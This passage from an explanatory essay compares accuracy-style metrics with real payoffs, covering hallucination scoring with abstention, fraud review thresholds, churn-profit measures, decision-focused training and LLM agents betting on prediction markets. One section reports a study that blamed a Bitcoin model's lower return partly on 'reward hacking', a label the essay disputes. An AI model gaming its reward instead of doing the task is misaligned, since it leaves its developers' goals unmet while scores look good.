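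The score does leave out what it costs a user to get no answer and have to look elsewhere. If an abstention costs a points, the threshold falls to

(L − a) / (L + 1)

With L = 3 and a = 0.4, the threshold t is 65% instead of 75%. Y loses 16 points for its 40 abstentions, reducing its score from 28 to 12, still well above X's −60. X would outscore Y only if the penalty for each abstention were more than 2.2 points. A test can therefore account for the harm of abstaining by using a lower t, with no other change to the method.

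### What has changed since 2025

Developers and test makers have changed their grading only in part. Kalai and colleagues report that Anthropic used a "net score", right answers minus wrong ones, in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but the December 2025 version that Kalai and colleagues cite gives no numerical values for these outcomes.

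Artificial Analysis counts hallucinations in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. In version 5, announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Most of the rest of the index gives no credit for abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, two of the tests with terminal tasks are pass or fail, and the questions from Humanity's Last Exam earn credit only for a right answer. A separate Artificial Analysis ranking, the Decision Index, uses multiple-choice questions from the same exam and includes an option to decline. Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to change, not just the specialised ones, and 5% of one index is a small step towards that.

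The way the index combines its two AA-Omniscience components also creates odd incentives. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, so an extra right answer raises the rate by shrinking the denominator. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining. A right answer would add about 0.09 points to its index and a wrong one would subtract about 0.12, so answering would raise its expected score only if it had more than about a 58% chance of being right. For Fable 5.1, a right answer would add 0.1 points through accuracy but subtract about 0.1 through the hallucination rate, so it would gain almost nothing by answering a skipped question even if it were certain to be right. As with F1, the implied threshold depends on the model's other results. Deducting a fixed number of points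 per error would avoid this.

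## Cases with unequal stakes

A trader bets each day on whether a share price will rise or fall, and is right on eight days out of ten. On each of those eight days the price moves by 0.5%, so the trader gains 4% in all. On each of the other two days it moves by 4%, so the trader loses 8%. The trader is 80% accurate but has lost about 4% overall. Someone who got the two big days right and the eight small ones wrong would have been 20% accurate and made about 4%.

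The payoff tables in earlier sections can't describe this trader, because they give every true positive the same value. When each bet wins or loses the size of the move,

average payoff = (2a − 1) × m + 2 × cov

where a is accuracy, m is the average size of a move, and cov is the covariance between being right (1 or 0) and the size of the move. The covariance is negative if the errors tend to fall on the large moves. For this trader the first term is 0.6 × 1.2% = 0.72% a day and the second is −1.12%, which leaves a loss of 0.4% a day. Accuracy, precision and F1 depend only on counts, so none of them can pick up the second term.

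### A threshold for each case

The payment company has so far treated every fraud as a loss of $200. Suppose $200 is only the average, with 180 of its 200 frauds being for $50 and the other 20 for $1,550. Two models each flag 200 of the 10,000 payments for a $10 review.

| | Model F | Model G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 frauds caught | 150 | 0 |
| $1,550 frauds caught | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.3% |
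| Precision | 75% | 8% |
| Payoff if every fraud cost $200 | $28,000 | $1,200 |
| Actual payoff | $5,500 | $22,800 |

Even the payoff calculation ranks the models wrongly if it uses the average fraud amount. Net benefit also ranks them wrongly, because it counts every true positive equally, whatever the size of the fraud.

The company can fix this by using the amount of each payment. Under the threshold rule, it should review a payment of amount A when p > 10/A. The threshold is 20% for a $50 payment and about 0.6% for a $1,550 payment. A team with time for only 100 reviews should rank payments by the expected saving, p × A, rather than by p alone.

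### Forecast errors and trading profits

Economists were puzzled that companies pay for professional forecasts even when a naive forecast is about as good by the usual error measures. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, explained this by calculating what users could earn from the forecasts. They found only very weak relationships between profit and measures such as root-mean-squared error. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, add that for US Treasury bill rates, larger errors often correlated with higher profits. Profit did correlate with directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that correctly predict the direction of change.

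That makes sense for a trader who only has to decide whether to buy or sell. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives an extreme example, in which a price rises by 0.5 each period. One forecaster predicts a fall of 0.5 and is wrong by 1. A second predicts a rise of 100.5 and is wrong by 100, but a trader who follows that forecast makes money.

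A forecaster can also have real skill at predicting direction and barely reduce the error. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, assumes that the chance of being right doesn't depend on the size of the move. The best possible forecast then lowers mean squared error, compared with always predicting no change, by a share

κ × (2a − 1)²

where κ depends on how the sizes of the moves are distributed. Zhang estimates κ at 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500. Directional accuracy in finance is typically between 55% and 60%, which corresponds to a reduction of only 0.55% to 2.2%. Small imperfections in the forecast, or bad luck in the sample, can easily turn that into an increase.

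Zhang's assumption effectively sets the covariance term to zero. It fails for the trader with 80% accuracy, and directional accuracy doesn't help there because it still only counts correct predictions. Batchelor (2011), in *Accuracy versus Profitability*, distinguishes frequent small movements from occasional large ones and gives examples from financial forecasting in which accuracy and profit move in opposite directions. Robette (2023), in *Does Improved Forecast Accuracy Translate to Business Value?*, simulated restocking decisions with data from the M5 forecasting competition and found that better accuracy didn't guarantee added value and could even reduce value.

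Dorfman and McIntosh worked out what a given forecast accuracy is worth in different markets. Using actual daily futures prices for corn and soybeans, they generated artificial forecasts that were right a chosen share of the time, on randomly chosen days. A simulated trader held one contract, switched sides when the forecast changed, and paid $50 for each purchase and sale. They simulated 5,000 years at each level of accuracy. At 1988 prices, for a trader who hardly minds risk, forecasts that were right 55% of the time were worth about −$1,700 a year in corn and +$6,400 in soybeans. Interpolating between their results gives a break-even accuracy of roughly 57% for corn and 52.5% for soybeans. Soybean prices moved more that year, so each correct forecast earned more relative to the cost of trading.

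They also tested which measure to use when choosing a forecaster. Every quarter for 16 years, they traded on whichever of three hog-price forecasts had done best over the previous year. Choosing by mean squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, and choosing by past profit earned $669. Choosing by past profit minus a penalty for risk earned between $669 and $911, depending on the size of the penalty. They call mean squared error "far inferior". But quarterly profits had a standard deviation of at least $2,000, so each average has a standard error of about $260, and the gap between $341 and $669 could be due to chance.

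*Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues that forecast evaluation should be tied more closely to decisions. It says that meteorologists had kept using decision theory to evaluate forecasts, while standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

### A more accurate Bitcoin model with a lower return

Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) found the same problem with a language model in *The Losing Winner*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to use daily Bitcoin prices, trading volumes and technical indicators to classify the next day's market as bullish, bearish or in "consolidation", which means little change. They first trained it on labelled historical examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a check on the format. The trained model classified significantly more days correctly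 than the original, but earned a lower cumulative return in a trading simulation.

This reward is accuracy. Suppose training makes a model right on 15 more quiet days in every hundred but wrong on two more days when the price crashes. Its accuracy rises by 13 percentage points, even though being right on a quiet day earns almost nothing and being wrong on a crash day loses a lot of money. *An Adaptive Multi Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025) makes the general point that a model can be right often and still do badly if it misses major rallies or fails to sell before a sharp fall.

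Jang and colleagues blame both a mismatch between the reward and the goal and "reward hacking". "Reward hacking" seems too strong, since it usually means exploiting a flaw to score well without doing the task, and this model improved at the task it was given.

The experiment covers one small model and one asset over one period. A few days can decide which of two Bitcoin strategies comes out ahead, so chance may account for some of the difference. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, warn that tests on short periods and few stocks make language models look like better traders than they are. Short tests can also make them look worse. The result illustrates that accuracy and return can diverge, but it doesn't show how often they do.

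### Expected maximum profit

Telephone companies try to predict which customers are about to leave (churn) so they can offer them a discount to stay. Churn researchers were early to include profit in their measures. *New insights into churn prediction in the telecommunication sector* proposed scoring a model by the profit it could generate if the company contacted whichever fraction of its customers made that profit largest.

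Expected maximum profit, a later version by Verbraken and colleagues, allows for uncertainty about whether customers will accept the offer. Höppner, Stripling and colleagues (2017), in *Profit Driven Decision Trees for Churn Prediction*, set out the formula. Let V be the value of keeping a customer, d the cost of the discount, f the cost of making contact, and γ the chance that someone who was about to leave accepts and stays. Contacting such a customer gains, on average,

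γ(V − d) − f

Contacting a customer who would have stayed anyway loses the discount d, which that customer also takes, plus the contact cost f. The suggested defaults are a customer value V of €200, d = €10 and f = €1. If 30% of would-be leavers accept the offer, contacting one gains €56 on average, while contacting a customer who would have stayed loses €11. The best threshold is then a predicted probability of leaving of 11/67, or about 16%. If only 10% accept, the threshold rises to about 38%.

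Since nobody knows γ in advance, the measure uses the most profitable threshold for each value of γ and averages the profits over a beta distribution. It resembles Hand's H-measure, except that the uncertainty is about the success of the offer. Both depend only on the order in which a model ranks the customers.

However, V is the same for everybody. The standard software, Bravo, vanden Broucke and Verbraken's *EMP* (2025), also takes a single constant. *Profit-driven churn prediction for the mutual fund industry* adapts the earlier maximum-profit measure to a Chilean fund company, whose customers differ widely in value, by giving each customer segment its own threshold.

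### Customer-specific values

Manzoor, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *e-Profits*, go further and estimate a value for each customer:

V_i = monthly revenue × profit margin / (1 − r_i)

Here r_i is the customer's estimated chance of staying, capped at 99.5%. A model earns V_i minus the contact and discount costs for each leaver it flags, and loses those costs for each flagged customer who would have stayed.

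They compared six models, all built from decision trees, on an IBM dataset of 7,043 telephone customers. The table shows the models after tuning for AUC. The last column covers the 20% of customers who appear most profitable to target.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | e-Profits, all customers | e-Profits, top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainable boosting machine | 80.9% | 0.60 | 399,408 | 15,929 |
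| XGBoost | 80.2% | 0.59 | 378,301 | 13,631 |
| Random forest | 80.0% | 0.57 | 335,472 | 3,606 |
| Gradient boosting | 79.8% | 0.59 | 374,947 | 7,921 |
| CatBoost | 79.7% | 0.58 | 390,116 | 29,420 |
| LightGBM | 78.8% | 0.56 | 359,836 | 18,952 |

The explainable boosting machine is the best model by accuracy, F1 and total profit. CatBoost ranks fifth by accuracy but second by total profit. The rankings change much more among the top 20%, where CatBoost earns nearly twice as much as the explainable boosting machine, and LightGBM rises from last to second.

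On the second dataset, from Maven, total profit and F1 rank the models in the same order. LightGBM leads among the top 20% of customers, but only by 8,646 to 8,602. Manzoor and colleagues conclude that their metric "significantly reshapes classifier rankings", which fits the results for the top 20% of IBM's customers much better than the other results. The two datasets also have the same number of customers, so they may be versions of the same records rather than independent tests.

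The study provides little evidence about AUC, because the figures it lists as AUC appear to be balanced accuracy. Recalculating balanced accuracy from the IBM accuracy and F1 figures gives nearly the same numbers. One version of XGBoost, tuned for expected maximum profit, has a stated AUC of only 55%, which would mean it ranks customers almost at random. But the tenth of customers it ranks highest contains 2.8 times the average share of leavers, close to the best model's 3.0 and far more than a nearly random ranking would produce.

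The same version of XGBoost yielded nothing from the top 20%. The threshold is a more likely cause than the fixed assumptions in expected maximum profit, to which Manzoor and colleagues attribute such zeros. Expected maximum profit evaluates a ranking at its most profitable threshold, whereas e-Profits uses the model's existing flags. This model's accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged only about 4% of customers.

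### What e-Profits assumes about retention

The formula credits a model with the whole of V_i whenever it flags someone who was about to leave, as if every such customer accepted the offer. In the paper's own example, a customer worth 150 brings in 130 after costs. If 30% of leavers accepted, and the discount cost nothing when refused, the average would be about 36. (Whether an offer changes what customers do is a further question, which no churn prediction answers.)

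The formula also assumes that a customer persuaded not to leave is afterwards as loyal as others who have been with the company equally long. Small errors in r_i matter a great deal, because raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the customer's value, and at the cap of 99.5% a customer is worth 200 months of profit, or nearly 17 years.

Because the formula adds up monthly profits, r_i should be the chance of staying for another month. Manzoor and colleagues put the average retention rate in the IBM data at about 77%. If that were a monthly rate, customers would stay for little more than four months on average, which seems far too short for a telephone contract.

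These choices affect which model ranks first. The figures in the table are calculated with a retention rate that depends on how long each customer has been with the company. With one average rate for all customers, the total for the explainable boosting machine falls from 399,408 to 253,196, and CatBoost overtakes it with 259,429.

The costs are also assumptions. In the example, the discount costs 10% of the customer's value, and contact costs 30% of the discount, with a minimum of 5. For any customer worth more than about 167, the two costs total 13% of that value, so the best threshold is 13%. Judging from its accuracy and F1, the explainable boosting machine flagged about 21% of customers and missed nearly half of the leavers, so its threshold was probably much closer to the usual 50%. Lowering the threshold might have raised profit by more than switching to another model would.

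### Training on payoff

A developer could use payoff to train a model as well as to compare finished models. The best-known proposal is *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* by Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), which deals with decisions such as choosing a route from predicted travel times. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes and another takes 32. A model that predicts 33 and 31 is off by only a few minutes but sends the driver the slower way. A model that predicts 60 and 62 is off by half an hour on both routes but picks the faster one. Elmachtoub and Grigas score a prediction by how much worse the resulting decision is than the best one, so the first model has a loss of 2 minutes and the second has a loss of zero.

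This score is hard to train on because it moves in jumps. Changing a predicted time has no effect on the score until the other route is predicted to be faster, so the training algorithm usually gets no information about which way to adjust the model. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute that changes continuously and is never lower than the original score.

Training on payoff helps most when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the training can shift the model's errors to where they do little harm. Suppose the payment company has three groups of 1,000 payments, with fraud rates of 2%, 7% and 40%, and each fraud again costs $200. The company's model can output only two different probabilities, so it has to give two of the groups the same one.

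| Trained to minimise | Groups merged | Stated probabilities | Payoff, $10 review | Payoff, $40 review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 2% and 7% | 4.5% and 40% | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Regret with a $10 review | 7% and 40% | 2% and 23.5% | $74,000 | $14,000 |

Squared error favours merging the two groups with similar rates, but the 5% threshold lies between them, so the company misses $4,000 from the 7% group. Training on regret avoids that loss, but the resulting model is much worse if the price of a review rises to $40, because it doesn't separate the 7% group from the 40% group. The tamoxifen model in the section on scoring rules had the same weakness, doing well at the thresholds doctors use for that drug and badly at others.

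In simulated route and portfolio problems, Elmachtoub and Grigas found their method especially useful when the model was too simple for the data. Linear models trained with it tended to beat random forests, which are far more flexible. Höppner and colleagues tested their method, ProfTree, on real customer data from several telephone companies. ProfTree uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for the decision tree with the highest expected maximum profit, and they report significantly higher profits than with ordinary tree methods. One would expect a gain here, because a single decision tree is a fairly limited model.

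The case for ordinary training is that a good enough model doesn't need to be trained on the decision. If the company's model could state three probabilities, it would learn 2%, 7% and 40%, and the threshold rule would then give the right decision at any review price. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved that, with enough data, estimating first and then optimising gives lower regret than training on the decision when the model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent the true probabilities. Roughly, this is because training on the decision uses which side of the threshold a case falls on but ignores how far away it is. When the model is misspecified, training on the decision gives lower regret.

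No real model is correctly specified, but a flexible one with plenty of data may be close. The churn study by Manzoor and colleagues gives a rough indication of what is left to gain, because they also tuned their models' settings directly for e-Profits. On the IBM data, this changed total profit by between −1.6% and +3.5% compared with tuning for AUC. Profit in the top 20% rose more, from 7,921 to 29,315 for gradient boosting. On the Maven data, profits were the same for all six models. These figures probably understate what training on payoff from the start could do, because tuning a few settings is a much weaker intervention.

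Rewarding profit might fix the model in *The Losing Winner*, but the return on one trade is mostly noise, so the reward would often go to lucky guesses. *Trade-R1* (2026) trains a stock-picking model on market returns but also checks whether the model's reasoning is sound and consistent with the facts.

Returns over a longer period are less noisy, but they don't isolate skill either. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested ten language-model agents on Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026 and split their returns into three parts: the whole market's movement, common investment styles, and the choice of individual shares. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest return, 85%. Yet nine of the ten agents, including Qwen, lost money on their choice of shares, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, gained only 0.2% from it. A model trained on total return over that period could have learned to copy the styles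 that happened to do well without getting better at choosing shares.

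## Betting against a market price

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract bought at $0.60 breaks even on average if the event has a 60% chance, so traders read the price as the market's estimate of the event's probability. Two of the largest prediction markets are Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Bookmakers' odds convert to the same terms, since a bookmaker who pays back $2 on a winning $1 bet is in effect selling two of these contracts at $0.50 each.

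A buyer who pays q gains 1 − q if the event happens and loses q if it doesn't. In the threshold rule, b is therefore 1 − q and h is q, so

c = q / (q + 1 − q) = q

The best threshold for placing a bet is the market price, so a bet earns nothing on average when the correct probability equals the price. A betting model is therefore useful only if its probabilities differ from the price, whereas a fraud model can be useful even if it only confirms what everyone suspects.

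Someone who buys contracts at $0.85 and is right 80% of the time gets back $0.80 for each $0.85 spent, and so loses 5 cents per contract. Someone who buys at $0.50 needs to be right only 55% of the time to gain 5 cents. For any set of contracts that a trader holds until they pay out,

average profit per contract = share that win − average price paid

A bettor's profit depends on the market price as well as on accuracy, and accuracy doesn't account for that price. Neither does the Brier score, because it averages regret over all thresholds, whereas a bettor faces one threshold at a time, set by the price.

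### Accuracy and price in 222 million trades

Joshua Della Vedova analysed 222 million prediction-market trades. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, which summarises his paper, retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million.

A trader can profit without any opinion about the outcome. Suppose a bot offers to buy Yes and No contracts at $0.48 each, and a different customer accepts each offer. The bot pays $0.96 for a pair that always pays $1, so it earns an average of 2 cents per contract even though it is right on only half of them. The customers have in effect bought the opposite sides at $0.52 each. They are also right half the time, but lose an average of 2 cents each.

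Quantpedia attributes about 70% of the bots' advantage to buying earlier and the rest to getting better prices on each order. The bots bought on average more than eight days before a contract was settled, while casual traders bought about three days before. Traders who wait can predict the winner more accurately, but by then the contract may cost $0.85 instead of $0.50.

How profits and losses are split between forecasting and execution depends on what counts as a fair price at the moment of a trade. Della Vedova found that the usual choice, the average price weighted by trading volume, creates a spurious negative correlation between the two skills. The split is therefore less certain than the profits and losses themselves.

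The pattern may also be limited to yes/no contracts. Della Vedova repeated the analysis on 14.1 million share options from CBOE, a Chicago exchange. Accuracy and execution were again almost unrelated, but this time accuracy and profit rose together. Option traders choose a strike price and an expiry date as well as a direction, which may give a good forecaster more ways to profit.

### A worse forecast that makes money

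Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it does costs $0.50. One forecaster says 45% and buys No at the same price, which wins 40% of the time and loses 10 cents on average. Another says 90% and buys Yes, which wins 60% of the time and gains 10 cents on average. The 45% forecast is much closer to the true probability and has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 compared with 0.33 (lower is better). The second forecaster still profits because 90% is on the same side of the market price as the true probability.

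This possibility is one reason *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures. It describes the Brier score as absolute, because it depends only on the forecast and the outcome, and market return as relative, because it depends on the price. In its benchmark, Prophet Arena, language models forecast events listed on Kalshi, 76% of them in sport. The benchmark then spends $1 on each contract, buying Yes or No, whichever looks cheaper relative to the model's forecast.

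| Forecaster | Brier score | Money back per $1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market but still lost almost 6 cents per dollar. The difference in score is well within the margin of error of 0.006, so GPT-5 may not have been better. A forecaster that repeated the market's own probabilities would have lost about 10 cents per dollar, which suggests that betting on every contract at these prices was itself costly. A sensible bettor would skip contracts where the model and the price nearly agree. Grok 4 had the second-best Brier score of the five models but only the fourth-best return, though the margins of error on the returns are too wide to rank the models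 in the middle of the table.

Yang and colleagues also found that several models forecast better than the market long before an event but worse in the last hours, when prices reflected news sooner than the models' forecasts did. A model's advantage over the market can therefore disappear even as its Brier score improves.

### Splitting profit into score and disagreement

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, by Gu, Kagan and colleagues, gives an exact relation between a forecast's score and the profit from betting on it, for a bettor who sizes each bet by a particular rule. Under the Brier version of the rule, the bettor buys 4(p − q) Yes contracts, where p is the forecast and q is the price. A negative number means buying No contracts.

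Gu and colleagues add up the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles the Brier score used so far. With y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

4(p − q)(y − q) = [2(q − y)² − 2(p − y)²] + 2(p − q)²

The left side is the profit, and multiplying out the right side gives the same expression. The part in square brackets is the score gap, or how much better the forecast scored than the price did. The last term is the divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the price. Since the equation is true for either outcome, it is also true on average. A large order pushes the price up as it fills, and subtracting this extra cost, the liquidity loss, gives the full theorem:

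expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

If the forecast is again 90%, the price is $0.50 and the true chance is 60%, the bettor buys 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 contracts. The expected score is 0.66 for the forecast and 0.50 for the price, so the gap is 0.50 − 0.66 = −0.16. The divergence is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. If the order doesn't move the price, expected profit is −0.16 + 0.32 = $0.16, which is 10 cents on each of the 1.6 contracts.

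| Forecast | Bet | Score gap | Divergence | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.2 No contracts | −0.025 | 0.005 | −$0.02 |
| 65% | 0.6 Yes contracts | +0.015 | 0.045 | $0.06 |
| 90% | 1.6 Yes contracts | −0.16 | 0.32 | $0.16 |

Only the 65% forecast scores better than the price, but the 90% forecast earns more because it leads to a larger bet. Both earn 20% per dollar staked.

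Gu and colleagues call the divergence a bonus, which is a little misleading. If the market price is exactly right, disagreeing with it lowers the expected score by as much as it raises the divergence, so the expected profit is zero. Disagreeing is profitable only when the correct price is on the same side of the market price as the forecast.

Because the divergence is never negative, however, the theorem guarantees that a forecast that scores better than the price earns money on average, provided the liquidity loss is no larger than the divergence. The guarantee holds whatever the real probability is, which matters because nobody observes it. Gu and colleagues also prove that essentially no other way of choosing bets has this guarantee.

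For a single yes/no contract, that second result adds little. If a forecast is closer to the true chance than the price is, it is always on the right side of the price, so a bet of any size on that side makes money on average. Bet size matters when there are many contracts. Suppose ten contracts cost $0.50 each. On nine of them, a model's forecast is 52% when the true chance is 45%. On the tenth, its forecast is 90%, which is exactly right. The model's average Brier score is far better than the market's. But if the bettor buys one of each contract, the nine small mistakes lose 45 cents in total on average and the tenth contract gains 40 cents. Under the rule, the bettor buys only 0.08 of each of the nine and 1.6 of the tenth, and gains about 60 cents on average.

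### Kelly staking

The best-known rule for sizing bets is the Kelly criterion, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956. It chooses the share of the bettor's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For a Yes contract the share is

(p − q) / (1 − q)

if p is the true probability. With a 60% chance and a price of $0.50, the bettor should stake 20%. After six wins and four losses, $100 would have grown to about $122.

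A bettor who believes the chance is 90% stakes 80% instead. Each win multiplies the money by 1.8 and each loss by 0.2, so the same ten results turn $100 into about $5. Every bet had a positive expected profit, but the bettor lost nearly everything by staking too much. For this reason, many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of what the formula recommends.

Kelly can also fail when there are more than two outcomes. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a forecast for three outcomes has a better Brier score than the market prices, but a bettor who follows Kelly loses money on average, because the stakes are set as if the forecast were correct.

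### Tests on 18 sets of AI forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested these staking rules on 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. The forecasts came from 18 combinations of AI model and prompt. The table shows some of the results under the Brier rule, as percentages of the money staked. The letter B marks one version of the prompt.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
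| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | 15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8% |

In these data, a model's forecasting score relative to the market price was a fairly good guide to its profit. All five models that scored better than the market made money, with returns between 26% and 39%. Of the 13 that scored worse, only GPT-5.5 (B) had a return clearly above zero. It returned 16.8%, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 33.3%, but as the best of 13 results, this probably includes some luck.

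The staking rule made a large difference to returns. With equal stakes on every contract, the same forecasts would have returned about 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (B), 2% for Claude Fable 5 and 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But for most of the weaker models, equal stakes did about as well as the Brier rule.

Kelly staking did very badly, and many models lost their whole bankroll. An error in the staking formula may be part of the reason. The printed formula divides by 1 − q for every bet, but the correct divisor for a No bet is q. If a Yes contract costs $0.95 and the forecast is 85%, the printed formula stakes twice the bankroll on No, using borrowed money, while the correct formula stakes about 11%. If the test used the printed formula, its results are weak evidence about Kelly staking itself.

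To see how much returns can vary between forecasters with the same Brier score, the researchers also created four artificial ones by shifting real market prices up or down. All four scored slightly worse than the market, but they differed in how often and how far they departed from the market price. Under the Brier staking rule, their losses ranged from 30% to 77%.

These returns all come from a simulation that fills every order, whatever its size, at the quoted price. One of the paper's authors works for the research arm of Kalshi, which charges traders fees.

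Gu and colleagues then let Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with $200 of real money. After 26 days it had $360.67, a gain of 80%, although only about half of its trades won. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. The trial shows that the method can work with real fees and with orders that don't always fill, at least for very small stakes, but it was much too short to show that the profits would continue. The agent also used a slightly different strategy in this trial. It kept adjusting its holdings as prices changed, so it could profit by predicting the next price without knowing the outcome.

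### Accuracy and return in PolyBench

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) gave seven language models news and Polymarket prices between 6 and 12 February 2026. The models could skip any contract, so accuracy counts only the positions they took. The simulation staked up to $10 on each position, in proportion to the model's stated confidence, and filled the orders from offers recorded at the time.

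| Model | Accuracy | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | +6.2% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | +17.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | −9.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% |

Five of the seven models lost money. MiMo earned nearly three times as much as Gemini, though it was right much less often. Trinity was right on fewer than half of its bets but lost less than GPT-OSS, which was right on 58%. These results would make sense if some models mostly bought expensive favourites and others bought cheap long shots.

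The ranking of the two winners is probably not reliable. A few correct bets on unlikely events returned more than 1,000% each and caused visible jumps in the models' profits. Cheng and colleagues report that MiMo's average return per trade was 0.02 times the standard deviation, and Gemini's was 0.01 times. Even with about 5,100 trades, the most either could have made, neither average would be clearly different from zero.

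The profits also shrank as the stakes grew, because larger orders used up the cheapest offers and the bettor had to pay more for the rest. Gemini's advantage disappeared as stakes approached $1,000, and MiMo's at about $500.

### The same picks with different bets at the World Cup

The four agents in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, but their returns ranged from −18.1% for Claude to +10.3% for Grok. Their accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 68.3%, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

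Claude had the best Brier score of the four, narrowly ahead of Grok, but was the only one to lose money. Its forecasts all mentioned the odds, but it bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, compared with 5% for Grok, and won only a third of its bets. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident.

According to the paper's abstract, betting against the market was unprofitable for all four agents. In the paper's table, however, Grok's five such bets returned 33%. Five bets are too few to support a conclusion, and the other three agents all lost money on such bets.

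Grok's profit may not reflect skill either. Favourites won more often at this tournament than their odds implied, and betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned about 10% without any forecasting.

### Overconfidence in selected bets

A model's forecasts can be right on average but too high for the bets they lead to. Suppose 1,000 horses each have a 10% chance of winning, and the odds reflect this correctly. A model gives 15% to half of them and 5% to the other half, more or less at random, so its average forecast is the correct 10%. A bettor who follows the model backs only the horses whose forecasts are higher than the odds imply. These are the horses it overestimated at 15%, and a tenth of them win.

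*JockeyBench* found this pattern in Japanese horse racing. Language models forecast 324 races without seeing the odds, and a staking rule then bet on a model's top choice if the model's estimate of its chance of winning was high enough relative to the odds. Across all races, one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its top choices an average chance of 17.9%, and 22.1% of them won, so its estimates were too low on average. Among the bets the rule selected, it predicted 17.5%, but only 7.2% won. All nine models in this comparison were overconfident about their selected bets.

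Of the 29 model configurations in the main test, 25 forecast better than assigning every horse in a race the same chance. But all 29 lost money on average, and only 13 of 145 separate runs ended in profit. This is partly because the Japan Racing Association keeps about 20% of the money bet. A horse that attracts a tenth of the money pays about $8 on a $1 bet instead of $10, so the horse needs a 12.5% chance of winning for the bet to break even.

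The final odds were also a better forecast than any of the models produced. Their log score was 0.757 better than that of equal chances, compared with 0.525 for the best model. When the researchers gave the models the odds, the models' forecasts moved towards the market's price.

The staking rule was a version of Kelly that capped each bet at 1% of the bankroll, and 96% of bets reached the cap. The losses therefore came from the choice of horses and the 20% deduction, rather than from Kelly's large stakes.

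### What a model adds to the price

A bettor wants to know whether a model contains any information that the price lacks. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* offers a direct test. It combines the model's probabilities with the bookmaker's final ones, after removing the bookmaker's margin, according to

combined probability ∝ price^(1 − w) × model^w

and finds the weight w that gives the best log loss. A weight of zero means the model adds nothing.

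The model, which estimates each Italian football club's attack and defence from past goals, predicted 53.4% of results correctly, against 54.8% for the market, so it looks almost as good on accuracy alone. But when its forecast was combined with the market price, giving the model any weight above zero made the combined forecast worse. A second model, based on shots on target, received a weight of 0.35 when combined with the first, so it contained information the first lacked. It also received a weight of zero when combined with the market price.

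The test used the last prices before kick-off where they were available. It doesn't rule out a profit from betting days earlier, before the price reflected the same information.

Trading on a model's forecasts often makes money if the model scores better than the market price and loses money if it scores worse. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared Kalshi's prices for the 2024 US elections with forecasts based on opinion polls. In the national presidential race, the poll-based models had Brier scores of 0.241 to 0.252, while Kalshi and the other large markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better). Trading against Kalshi on the forecasts of any poll-based model would have lost money in every group of presidential contests.

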